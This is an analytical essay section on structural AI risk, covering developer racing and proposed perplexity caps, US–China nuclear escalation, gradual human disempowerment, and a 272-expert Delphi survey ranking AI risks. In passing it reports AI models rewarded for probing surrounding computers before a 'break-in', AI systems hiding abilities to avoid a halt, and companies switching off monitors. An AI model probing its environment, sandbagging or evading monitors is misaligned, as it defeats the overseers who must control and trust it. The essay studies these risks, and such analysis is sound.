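By September the leaders of both companies were calling for more than separate pauses. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) cautions that other forces were still pushing for faster development. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Audits can still make each system safer, but in Gan's model they do not slow the race, because every company gains as much as before from going faster.

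OpenAI's leaders went further on 30 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, adds that the limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grows.

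An agreement of this kind needs a number that everyone can check. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting what comes next is, on average, about as hard for the model as choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number means a better model. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even if they wanted to cooperate. A fixed perplexity limit would at least give companies a definite threshold, although nobody knows whether the danger starts there.

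Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, so a cap would encourage developers to do more of it. That would be undesirable because, before the break-in, reinforcement learning had sometimes rewarded OpenAI's models for probing the computers around them.

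In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates that models anyone can download still improved at fixed perplexity, about half as fast as the best of them did overall (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov thinks it far from certain that leading companies' models behave the same way, but if they do, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

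Pachocki admits that publishing the figures also gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In Armstrong's model, such knowledge makes a close race more dangerous. Yet without some information, no company can tell whether the others are keeping to a limit. Companies could show the figures to inspectors but not to rivals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give outside evaluators access to the company's systems and data, though Anthropic also publishes the main measurements.

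So far, two close competitors have published sensitive data and called for limits that would bind them both, but neither has accepted a limit. A sceptic could also note that leading companies have an interest in rules that preserve everyone's current position. Even so, an agreement among the leading American developers looks much more achievable than it did when Kilian wrote.

### When the racers are governments

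Governments have more to lose than developers and fewer ways of checking on one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of AI if they believed they would otherwise fall behind a rival. It also argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground.

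Kilian describes a feedback loop between China and the United States that has completed at least one cycle, with each government taking steps that made sense to it. China removed barriers between civilian research and its armed forces, which deepened American distrust. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips, which created a black market and sped up the development of China's own chip industry.

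Zwetsloot and Dafoe raised the most serious worry, that AI could help a state find the nuclear weapons its rival relies on to retaliate. Countries harden these weapons or hide them, for example on submarines and mobile launchers, and AI could search satellite images and sensor data for the hidden ones faster than people can.

Suppose that a country has 20 hidden launchers, and that an enemy finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it finds them all is

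0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12 per cent. If AI raises the probability for each launcher to 0.99, the chance becomes 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or about 82 per cent. A modest-looking improvement in detection turns a hopeless first strike into one that would probably leave nothing to retaliate with.

The attacker must also destroy the launchers it finds. If it destroys nine in ten of them, the chance that none survives falls to about 1.5 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. Few leaders would start a nuclear war if, even in the second case, they faced a 90 per cent chance of retaliation.

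The assumption of independence matters even more. Launchers that share a hiding method tend to be found or missed together. In the extreme case, the enemy either sees through the method and finds all 20, or fails and finds none. Each launcher still has a 0.9 chance of discovery, but the chance that the enemy finds them all is now 90 per cent instead of 12. A country that hides its weapons in several unrelated ways is therefore much safer than one that uses only one, even if no single method is better.

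Neither side would know these probabilities, and Kilian points out that a suspected ability to destroy a country's weapons could upset the balance just as a real one could. A government that believes its launchers are visible may put them on higher alert or let commanders fire without waiting for orders. Either step would make an accidental war more likely.

AI might also advise the people deciding whether to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models act for eight invented nations. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between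 the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed markedly on some actions.

These games used models that are now several generations old, and the moves had no real consequences, so they don't show how today's models would behave, let alone what a president would do with a model's advice. The results are still a good reason for armed forces to run such games before relying on a model in a crisis.

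In November 2024 the leaders of the two largest rivals, Presidents Biden and Xi, affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no means of verification and covers only the final decision. A human who has ten minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning is formally in control but may have little choice in practice. The statement also leaves both countries free to use AI to look for each other's launchers.

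The agreement was probably possible because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so neither had to give up much. A limit on the speed of AI development would require both countries to give up something they value, and each would have to trust the other or inspect its data centres. Some easier measures against the nuclear danger need no such treaty. Whatever its rival does, a government can vary where it hides its nuclear weapons, or refuse to shorten the time its leaders have to decide.

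### Is it better to work upstream?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that expected losses are 100 units a year from accidents and 100 from misuse. Racing causes 30 of the units from accidents and 10 of those from misuse. A programme that cuts racing by 5 per cent saves

0.05 × (30 + 10) = 2 units

For the same money, a programme of better containment and monitoring cuts all accidents by 10 per cent and saves 10 units. To match it, the first programme would have to cut racing by

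10 / 40 = 25 per cent

The safeguards win easily here, even though racing lies behind a fifth of all the harm.

Different inputs can reverse the answer. If racing also brought an expected 60 units of loss from war, which monitors inside AI companies would do nothing to prevent, the total would be 100 and a 10 per cent cut would be enough. Gan's figures imply a far larger share for accidents. If a common rule really did lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 4 per cent, about 95 of the 100 units would come from racing, and with the 10 from misuse the programme would need to cut racing by less than 10 per cent. But that share comes from a scenario, and nobody has measured the real one. (What experts think about the danger from competition comes later.)

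Most of the effort to reduce racing would go into negotiations that either succeed or fail, so few programmes would produce a steady 5 per cent reduction. A one-in-ten chance of an agreement that halves racing gives an average reduction of 5 per cent, while an even chance gives 25 per cent, the amount needed in the first calculation. The decision therefore depends heavily on how likely an agreement is and how much ten more people could change that likelihood.

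The events of late 2026 have improved those odds for an agreement between companies. The main developers say they want limits, but they lack a measure that is hard to game and inspectors everyone trusts. A small team could work on both, at a cost closer to that of a monitoring project than of a treaty. An agreement between the United States and China to limit the speed of AI development has much less to build on, and a funder who expects to influence one within a few years would need to explain how.

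Further safeguards will probably also bring less benefit for their cost. OpenAI had no monitors on the tests that led to the break-in, so the first ones it added probably did a lot of good for little money. The next improvement will cost more, and the monitoring already adds a fifth to the computing power used by the work it covers. A company that pays for this while its rivals don't falls slightly further behind each month, so without a common rule it may eventually have a reason to switch the monitors off.

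## Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose influence over the world through many ordinary choices to let AI do work that people used to do, without anyone deciding on that outcome. By contrast, a company that switches off its monitors to keep up with rivals has made a decision that somebody could reverse. Gradual disempowerment involves no attack, and each AI system may do roughly what its buyer wanted. If the paper is right, work on misuse and accidents could miss this catastrophe.

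Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an earlier version of this idea in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano expected AI to get very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as raising profits or lowering the number of reported crimes. It would be worse at achieving what those numbers are supposed to stand for, such as useful products and safe streets. Society would get better at improving the numbers, while people slowly lost the ability to notice or correct the difference. Kulveit and colleagues focus more on what happens to institutions that no longer need people.

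### How the argument works

Economies, states and cultures serve people imperfectly, but much better than they might. Voting and consumer choice explain part of this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of the rest comes from these systems' need for people. An army needs soldiers who will obey, a treasury needs taxpayers with wages, and an idea spreads only if people repeat it. A ruler who treats people badly enough faces strikes, desertions and falling revenue. No society has ever done without human labour and thought, so it is hard to tell how much of our decent treatment depends on that need.

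AI could remove that need in each system:

- In the economy, firms that let AI do the work undercut firms that keep people. Wages fall, and with them the share of production that goes to what ordinary people want to buy.
- The state collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers. AI also replaces the officials and soldiers who could once have refused an order.
- In culture, AI produces more of what people read and watch, and keeps more of them company. Ideas that ruined the people who held them used to die out, partly because those people could no longer work or fight. AI can go on spreading such ideas.

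Each change makes the others harder to correct. A company that grows rich on AI can lobby for weaker rules, and a government that depends on its taxes has a reason to agree. AI-made media can make handing control to AI look sensible or even admirable. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and possibly can't keep themselves alive.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which a loss of human influence is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent, with no realistic way to reverse it. People could remain numerous and prosperous after such a loss. Permanence is the right test for setting priorities, because action on a reversible loss can wait for better evidence.

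### How long being needed protects people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns part of the argument into a bargaining model. Let θ be the fraction of its output that AI could produce without any human help, and x the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources, because that is all their help is worth to it. Trade can therefore keep people at their old standard of living only if

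1 − θ > x

Suppose AI makes the resources in human hands five times as productive. In Mohseni's formula, people then need only a fifth of the total, so trade can support them until AI can produce 80 per cent of its output alone. At 90 per cent, the most AI would offer is a tenth, half the share they need. (The model also requires a share large enough to sustain the human workforce.) A more capable AI doesn't change this condition unless it also becomes more independent. Even while the condition holds, an AI with much stronger bargaining power could give people only enough to keep them working.

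People also have leverage from the damage they could do if bargaining failed. If c is that damage as a fraction of everything the AI could produce, they need 1 − θ + c > x. Once AI is fully independent, people in the example would need to threaten damage worth more than a fifth of its potential output. A threat of fixed size, such as a fine, becomes a smaller fraction of that output each year as the output grows. Once the threat is too small, only the AI's alignment, meaning how much weight it gives to human welfare, keeps people as well off as before.

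Mohseni's example of a partner that is no longer needed is the horses and mules of the United States, whose number fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But the model assumes that AI will become independent, and doesn't show it. If new tasks for people keep appearing, θ may never get close to 1. An AI that doesn't need people might also leave them alone, and they would then be no worse off than before. Mohseni accepts this, but points out that an AI with open-ended goals would also want their land and energy.

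### Owners, voters and kings

The obvious objection is that humans, unlike the horses that tractors replaced, can own the machines that replace them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest critique so far, Tom Davidson argues that when wages disappear, the income goes to the humans who own the machines. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax AI companies and share out the money. The people with most of the money will still decide what AI makes, including films and news. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people's hands. He thinks extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as everyone being disempowered while AI does what it is asked.

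Kulveit replied in the comments that property depends on a state willing to enforce it. A co-author added that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. People can also keep formal authority after losing real influence. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes.

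The comparison with kings supports Kulveit's argument less than it seems to, because the kings' loss of power was closer to a violent takeover than to a slow drift that nobody notices. Another commenter pointed out that Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their powers with those examples in mind.

Voters are in a weaker position than owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. They will, but their votes matter only if officials carry out the result. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the danger to oil states, whose governments depend on oil revenue and so have less reason to look after their citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi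 Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say over who rules. Life in a state funded by AI would probably be closer to that than to mass starvation.

I find the critics more convincing than Kulveit and colleagues, at least about who would lose influence. One sceptic, commenting on the forum version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks for a single plausible story in which shareholders, politicians and dictators all lose out to AI, and no one there supplies a convincing one. Mohseni's model also fits well with power becoming concentrated in a few groups. In the model, if several groups can supply what AI needs, they undercut one another and none has leverage, so only those who control something scarce, such as chips, keep any.

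It may matter little to most people whether they lose their influence to machines or to a few hundred owners, but the remedies differ. Competition law, taxes and constitutional limits work against concentrated ownership but do much less against AI that nobody controls. Concern about concentration also has more support among specialists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from such concentration within five years above 10 per cent, even with practical countermeasures.

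### Would it take misaligned AI anyway?

Davidson also argues that everyone could be disempowered only if AI were misaligned. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn where events were heading, and the few dozen people who run the main states and companies could agree to stop. If Davidson is right, additional effort should go to alignment research, which already counts as work on accidents, and the scenario adds little to the case for structural work.

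The outcome depends largely on whom the AI obeys. Kulveit, replying to Davidson's post, expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, so that the people nominally in charge end up approving its decisions. If it served the president personally, the result would be closer to a dictatorship. One of Kulveit's co-authors on the paper thinks safe AI may cost so much more to run than unsafe AI that competitors won't use it even when it exists. The resulting misalignment would have a structural cause, much as Uber's disabled brake did.

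Davidson then tries to build the best case for the other side and finds it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, AI companies could make truthful systems but sell flattering ones because customers prefer them, and the companies eventually believe their own products. Few people hear a warning, and those who do take it as an insult. Davidson still doubts that changes this large would go uncorrected.

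Mohseni gives a reason why solving alignment once might not be enough. An AI that leaves resources to people has less to grow with than one that keeps everything. If the first kind leaves people a fifth of its resources, the second kind will spread unless its expected penalty is at least a fifth of its own. Monitors that catch half of the second kind would have to take 40 per cent of the resources of each one they catch. If the monitors are drawn from the same population of AI systems, they catch fewer as the second kind spreads. Alignment research can produce a well-behaved system, but someone also has to keep other systems from displacing it, which is partly a job for regulators.

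### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. People in them watch their influence disappear and hardly react, whereas English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did. Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently.

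This is a good objection to treating the scenario as a forecast. The lawsuits against Meta and OpenAI are recent examples of institutions responding, if slowly. But the Luddites lost, and a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If a studio could make a film without writers, it could wait for them to give up. Resistance therefore has its best chance while AI still depends on people. This supports Kulveit and colleagues on timing, even if they underestimate how much resistance there will be.

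### What the early evidence covers

The best data so far concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the risk that users would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements or let the AI make personal decisions for them. Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users asked for romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some who sent such messages regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me".

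Among conversations that users sent feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though that might reflect a change in who sends feedback. More worryingly, users gave conversations with such cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Consumer choice is supposed to help keep the economy serving people, but here it seems to reward the wrong thing, at least in the short term.

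Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, mostly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what the user did next. They also did not compare chatbot users with people who take bad advice from friends. And letting a chatbot write personal messages, such as love letters, does not reduce a person's influence over the state.

Evidence on learning has similar limits. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary school students an AI tutor for mathematics practice. After the researchers took the tutor away, students who had used a plain chatbot scored about 17 per cent lower than classmates who had never had one. A fairly simple change to the product, designing it to give hints instead of answers, largely avoided the damage. Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing influence. As Sharma and colleagues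 note, a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars may be no worse off with GPS.

Jobs matter more to the argument because it starts with wages. Qiao and colleagues believe that effects on employment are building up. Even if they are right, a clear fall in young people's employment in industries that use a lot of AI wouldn't show that AI was responsible, since higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring could reduce employment in the same industries. Researchers would need to compare similar firms that did and didn't adopt AI, then check whether the displaced workers found other jobs.

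The evidence of structural harm from AI agents is even weaker. In *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026), Merlin Stein of AISI called the structural risks of agents mostly theoretical. Stein sorted tools by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it or change something in the world. Tools of the last kind grew from 27 to 65 per cent of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Agents were doing much more by early 2026, but mostly in software development, which accounted for 90 per cent of downloads, and they were far from running a government. A download also doesn't show that an agent ever used the tool.

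Stein had fairly sudden harms in mind, such as many financial agents withdrawing money at once. The absence of such harms is little evidence for or against a slow loss of influence, which at this stage would look the same as no loss at all. Anyone who wants to test the argument therefore has to specify in advance what would count against it. Two candidates are a stable share of national income going to wages and a stable share of tax revenue coming from workers.

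### Act now or keep watch?

Davidson concludes that most of this work can wait. A coup or an AI takeover might leave no time to respond, while people can study a gradual process as it develops, with better AI to help them. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have already ceded authority.

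An invented example shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the danger is real, in which case it will cost 100 units. A programme costs 10 units, and if it starts today it removes half the danger, because nobody yet knows quite where to aim. Its expected net benefit is

0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5 units

If governments wait, they pay for a programme only if the danger turns out to be real. If better knowledge allows that later programme to remove 80 per cent of the danger, it is worth 0.3 × (80 − 10) = 21 units. Waiting is then much better than acting now, and it remains better as long as the later programme removes more than about 27 per cent. The slow onset is therefore a reason to delay only those measures that will still work later.

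Many measures can wait for evidence. A company can redesign a chatbot or an AI tutor whenever the evidence comes in. But measures that rely on people being needed may become harder to pass as that need shrinks. The paper on token taxes proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to help citizens. Davidson suggests using such taxes to give everyone a stake in the market, with a legal requirement to spend only the yearly return, so that people's income wouldn't depend on a new state decision each year. A heavy tax now would slow useful work for an uncertain gain, but a low one would at least set up the system needed to collect more later.

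Mohseni makes a similar case for binding AI to terms for the future while people can still halt its development, and for keeping the means to penalize it. Mohseni also advises against making a halt depend only on tests of what an AI can do, because that would give every capable system a reason to hide its abilities. Governments should track how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people.

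That kind of tracking is the cheapest place to start. Stein's method was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, and Kulveit and colleagues want research on how to tell whether AI is helping people or displacing them, and on where the tipping points are. A few economists and statisticians could begin this work for far less than it costs to monitor every agent inside an AI company. Until they have results, it would be hard to justify moving large sums from safeguards like that monitoring to preventing gradual disempowerment.

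## How 272 experts ranked the risks

When planners don have good measurements, they can still ask specialists. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk to rate 24 dangers on one scale. The dangers included weapons, misaligned AI, job losses and races between developers. Earlier surveys had mostly asked about the danger from AI as a whole, which doesn't help planners choose between kinds of work.

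The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous, and letting experts revise their answers clears up disagreements that come only from misreading a question. But the method can't provide evidence that none of the participants had.

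For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts scored each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no further safeguards aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average share of points that experts gave to catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity. Its second column applies the definitions of misuse, accident and structural risk, which the experts did not use.

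| Risk | Kind | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse or accident | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Structural | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | Mostly accident | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

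"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception, weapons design or self-copying, that could cause mass harm whether a criminal uses them or the AI system goes wrong. "Competitive dynamics" is the survey's name for race dynamics.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The average severity scores of the top five risks range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their exact order means little.

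In a separate question, all the experts were asked to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks got votes from 26.8 per cent, power centralisation from 23.5, disinformation and influence from 22.1, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality from 21.6 each. These favourites were all above the 12.5 per cent that each risk would have got if everyone had picked three at random, but none came close to a majority.

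### Misuse, accidents and structure compared

On these figures, structural risks rank close to misuse but not clearly above it. Power centralisation is 3.0 points below weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics is 4.4 points below. A rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the groups of raters as independent, puts the 4.4-point gap anywhere between −3 and 12 points. The survey therefore can't establish which of those two risks is more likely to end in catastrophe.

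Accidents are in the same range. The experts gave misaligned AI about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, almost the same as competitive dynamics. They gave governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that don't keep up with AI, about 14 per cent.

The survey does support the "near-term" part of Kilian's claim. The experts gave two structural risks about a one-in-six chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, which leaves much less time to respond than DeepMind's planners or the World Internet Conference assumed.

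The survey is less informative about international security, which is Kilian's subject. The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy and government were. They agreed that the national security sector was extremely vulnerable to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks, which fits better with putting misuse first. But the survey defined that sector as the armed forces, and an army can be well protected while relations between states get worse.

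All these comparisons depend on sorting the 24 risks into three groups, but many of them don't fit. Saeri and colleagues took their list from a catalogue with seven headings. Three risks come under malicious use, six under failures and limitations of AI systems, and six under socioeconomic and environmental harm. The other nine cover subjects such as privacy, discrimination and overreliance, where the same harm can come from a careless developer, a hostile user or a business model.

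Some of the awkward cases matter a good deal to the ranking:

- Dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest figure, could count as misuse or accident. The researchers note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs both here and under weapons.
- Weapons and cyberattacks include lone criminals but also governments' programmes for autonomous weapons, which are often a response to a rival's programme. Anyone who follows Kilian in calling AI-designed biological weapons structural moves part of the leading misuse risk into the structural group, and structure then comes out ahead by definition.
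- A flaw in an AI system's security is an accident until someone exploits it.
- Environmental harm comes from systems that work as intended and companies that wish nobody ill, yet it is usually clear whose data centre is using the electricity.

The experts' comments also show that the risk categories overlap. Several mentioned suicides after conversations with chatbots. One attributed these deaths to people's loss of autonomy, while another put them under competitive dynamics, reasoning that companies compete to keep users engaged. Both may be right, but then the same deaths count toward two risks.

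This double counting is built into the survey, because its definition of competitive dynamics refers to rivals releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". A catastrophe caused by such a system would count as both an accident and a result of competition. This overlap fits Kilian's premise that structural forces drive accidents. It also prevents us from comparing groups by adding up their percentages.

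Suppose that someone tried to combine them anyway. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or 85 per cent. If they were all different descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be as low as 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn against inferring a high one from their figures.

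### What the mitigation figures mean

With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell for every risk. For competitive dynamics it fell by about 10 percentage points, to 7 per cent, a cut of well over half. It fell by 9 points for weapons and cyberattacks and by 8 for misaligned AI, both cuts of a little under half. For power centralisation it fell by only 7 points. On these figures alone, slowing the race seems the best priority.

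Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the larger falls. The experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work to reduce them may already have begun, or the risks may have started higher and had further to fall. The survey can't separate these explanations. But a higher start does not explain everything, because weapons and power centralisation both started above competitive dynamics and fell by less. Some experts probably do consider competitive dynamics tractable.

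One of them commented that there were "very easy things" companies could do to cool the race. The expert suggested that developers jointly own an insurance company, which would police its members and set minimum standards. An AI disaster would hurt every developer's reputation, so they would all have a reason to join. The expert was less certain about what would work between countries.

The scenario itself may also explain part of the fall. It assumes that organisations and governments make sensible efforts to reduce the risks, but the main problem in a race is that each competitor is afraid to make such efforts alone. The scenario therefore assumes that much of this problem is already solved. Monitoring an AI system, by contrast, remains technically difficult even when everybody wants to do it. The 7 per cent may therefore measure how much safer the world would be without a race, but not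 how likely any programme is to stop one.

The scenario also doesn't specify what mitigation would cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that removing 9 points of risk from weapons cost $1 billion and removing 10 from competition cost $20 billion. Each dollar would then remove 18 times as much risk from weapons as from competition. The researchers deliberately kept the description of mitigation short, so different experts may have imagined anything from voluntary testing to a treaty. They say they did not ask how tractable each risk is, so the survey can't show where additional effort would do the most good.

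The five risks that stayed above 10 per cent even with mitigation were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for general readers, suggests that guardrails on AI models alone may not be enough for risks caused by competition, the replacement of workers or market concentration, and suggests adding competition policy and labour protections. But extra money isn't necessarily well spent on a persistent risk, which might persist because nobody has tried hard enough or because no affordable measure would work.

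The experts had clearer views on who should act. For nearly every risk, they gave most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI, and they considered users and the wider public most vulnerable. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals share false stories but platforms are "the best point of intervention". This supports focusing safeguards on the few companies whose systems are involved in many of the harms. But Saeri and colleagues doubt that those companies will do enough voluntarily while they are competing. They recommend regulation, liability and compulsory insurance to give the companies an incentive to install safeguards.

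### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

A 20 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years covers large economic losses as well as mass death. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told experts to rate it by whichever reached the highest level. A loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, therefore counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died, and fell into the same category as human extinction.

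Two experts gave examples of how easily financial losses alone could meet the threshold for a catastrophe. One pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries would together lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole became richer. Another argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to a catastrophe over five years. An expert with the same expectations who thought only of single disasters would have given a lower figure.

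This affects how the risks compare as well as the totals. Losses from cybercrime are fairly easy to convert into dollars, but a loss of trust between nuclear powers has no dollar value until a war starts. The scale did include intangible harms, such as a permanent authoritarian regime, but the researchers concede that its thresholds may be easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change. If so, the survey may understate structural risks.

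It is also unclear how much of the danger AI adds. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the forum post that announced the study, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not just AI. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital might otherwise have broken in by older methods. If, to use invented figures, the chance of a catastrophic attack were 21 per cent with AI and 15 per cent without it, AI would add only 6 percentage points. A participant raised the same problem during the survey, asking whether the experts should estimate total harm or compare it with the harm in a world without AI.

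### Who the experts were

The 272 experts were not a random sample. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers. Among those who gave their location, 79 per cent were in Europe or North America and only 17 people were in Asia, which is a weakness in a survey that covers rivalry with China. Only 12 worked for governments and nine for leading AI companies.

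Each expert also rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions. Weapons and cyberattacks had 84 raters, and competitive dynamics had 68. The ranking therefore compares opinions from different but overlapping groups. If people who study weapons are more pessimistic by temperament than people who study competition, weapons could rank higher even if the risks are equal.

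The question about top concerns avoids this problem, because everyone could choose from the whole list. Weapons still ranked above power centralisation, but only about nine more people chose them. Competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

Averages can hide disagreement. If four in five experts gave a risk a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and the rest gave it 87.5 per cent, the average would be 21.5 per cent, though no expert gave a figure close to that. This example is invented, but Saeri and colleagues did find that experts differed sharply over the probability of the worst outcomes. The intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how likely those experts are to be right.

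The last round also took place in November 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face, the wave of automated attacks a year later and the developers' calls for common limits. The first two would presumably have raised the experts' estimates for accidents and misuse, and the third might have made competition look easier to control.

### Risks that were not on the list

Kilian is partly concerned with over-the-horizon risks, and a survey of 24 named risks cannot rank one that nobody has named. The list was based on a catalogue of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, so someone had already identified every risk on it.

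The categories are broad enough to cover some surprises. An attack with a weapon that nobody has invented would still count as a weapons risk, and an expert could have allowed for it. One participant wrote that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict because they emerge as AI systems grow. But the experts would have given no points to a kind of harm with no obvious place on the list, and a planner who relied on the survey would treat that harm's probability as zero.

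Zero is clearly too low. A similar panel in 1930 could not have listed nuclear weapons, because physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, including about 1 in 10 from misaligned AI and about 1 in 30 each from engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks from human activity.

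These estimates are not directly comparable with the survey's. Ord's threshold is far higher than a million deaths, his period is 20 times as long, and his unforeseen risks could come from any technology, not only AI. Spread evenly over the century, a 1 in 30 chance is about 0.17 per cent for each five-year period.

Ord's figures are also personal judgements, and Ord warns that each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. The chance of an unforeseen catastrophe might then be anywhere from 1 in 90, a ninth of Ord's central estimate for misaligned AI, to 1 in 10, which equals that estimate. Current evidence could not narrow this range much.

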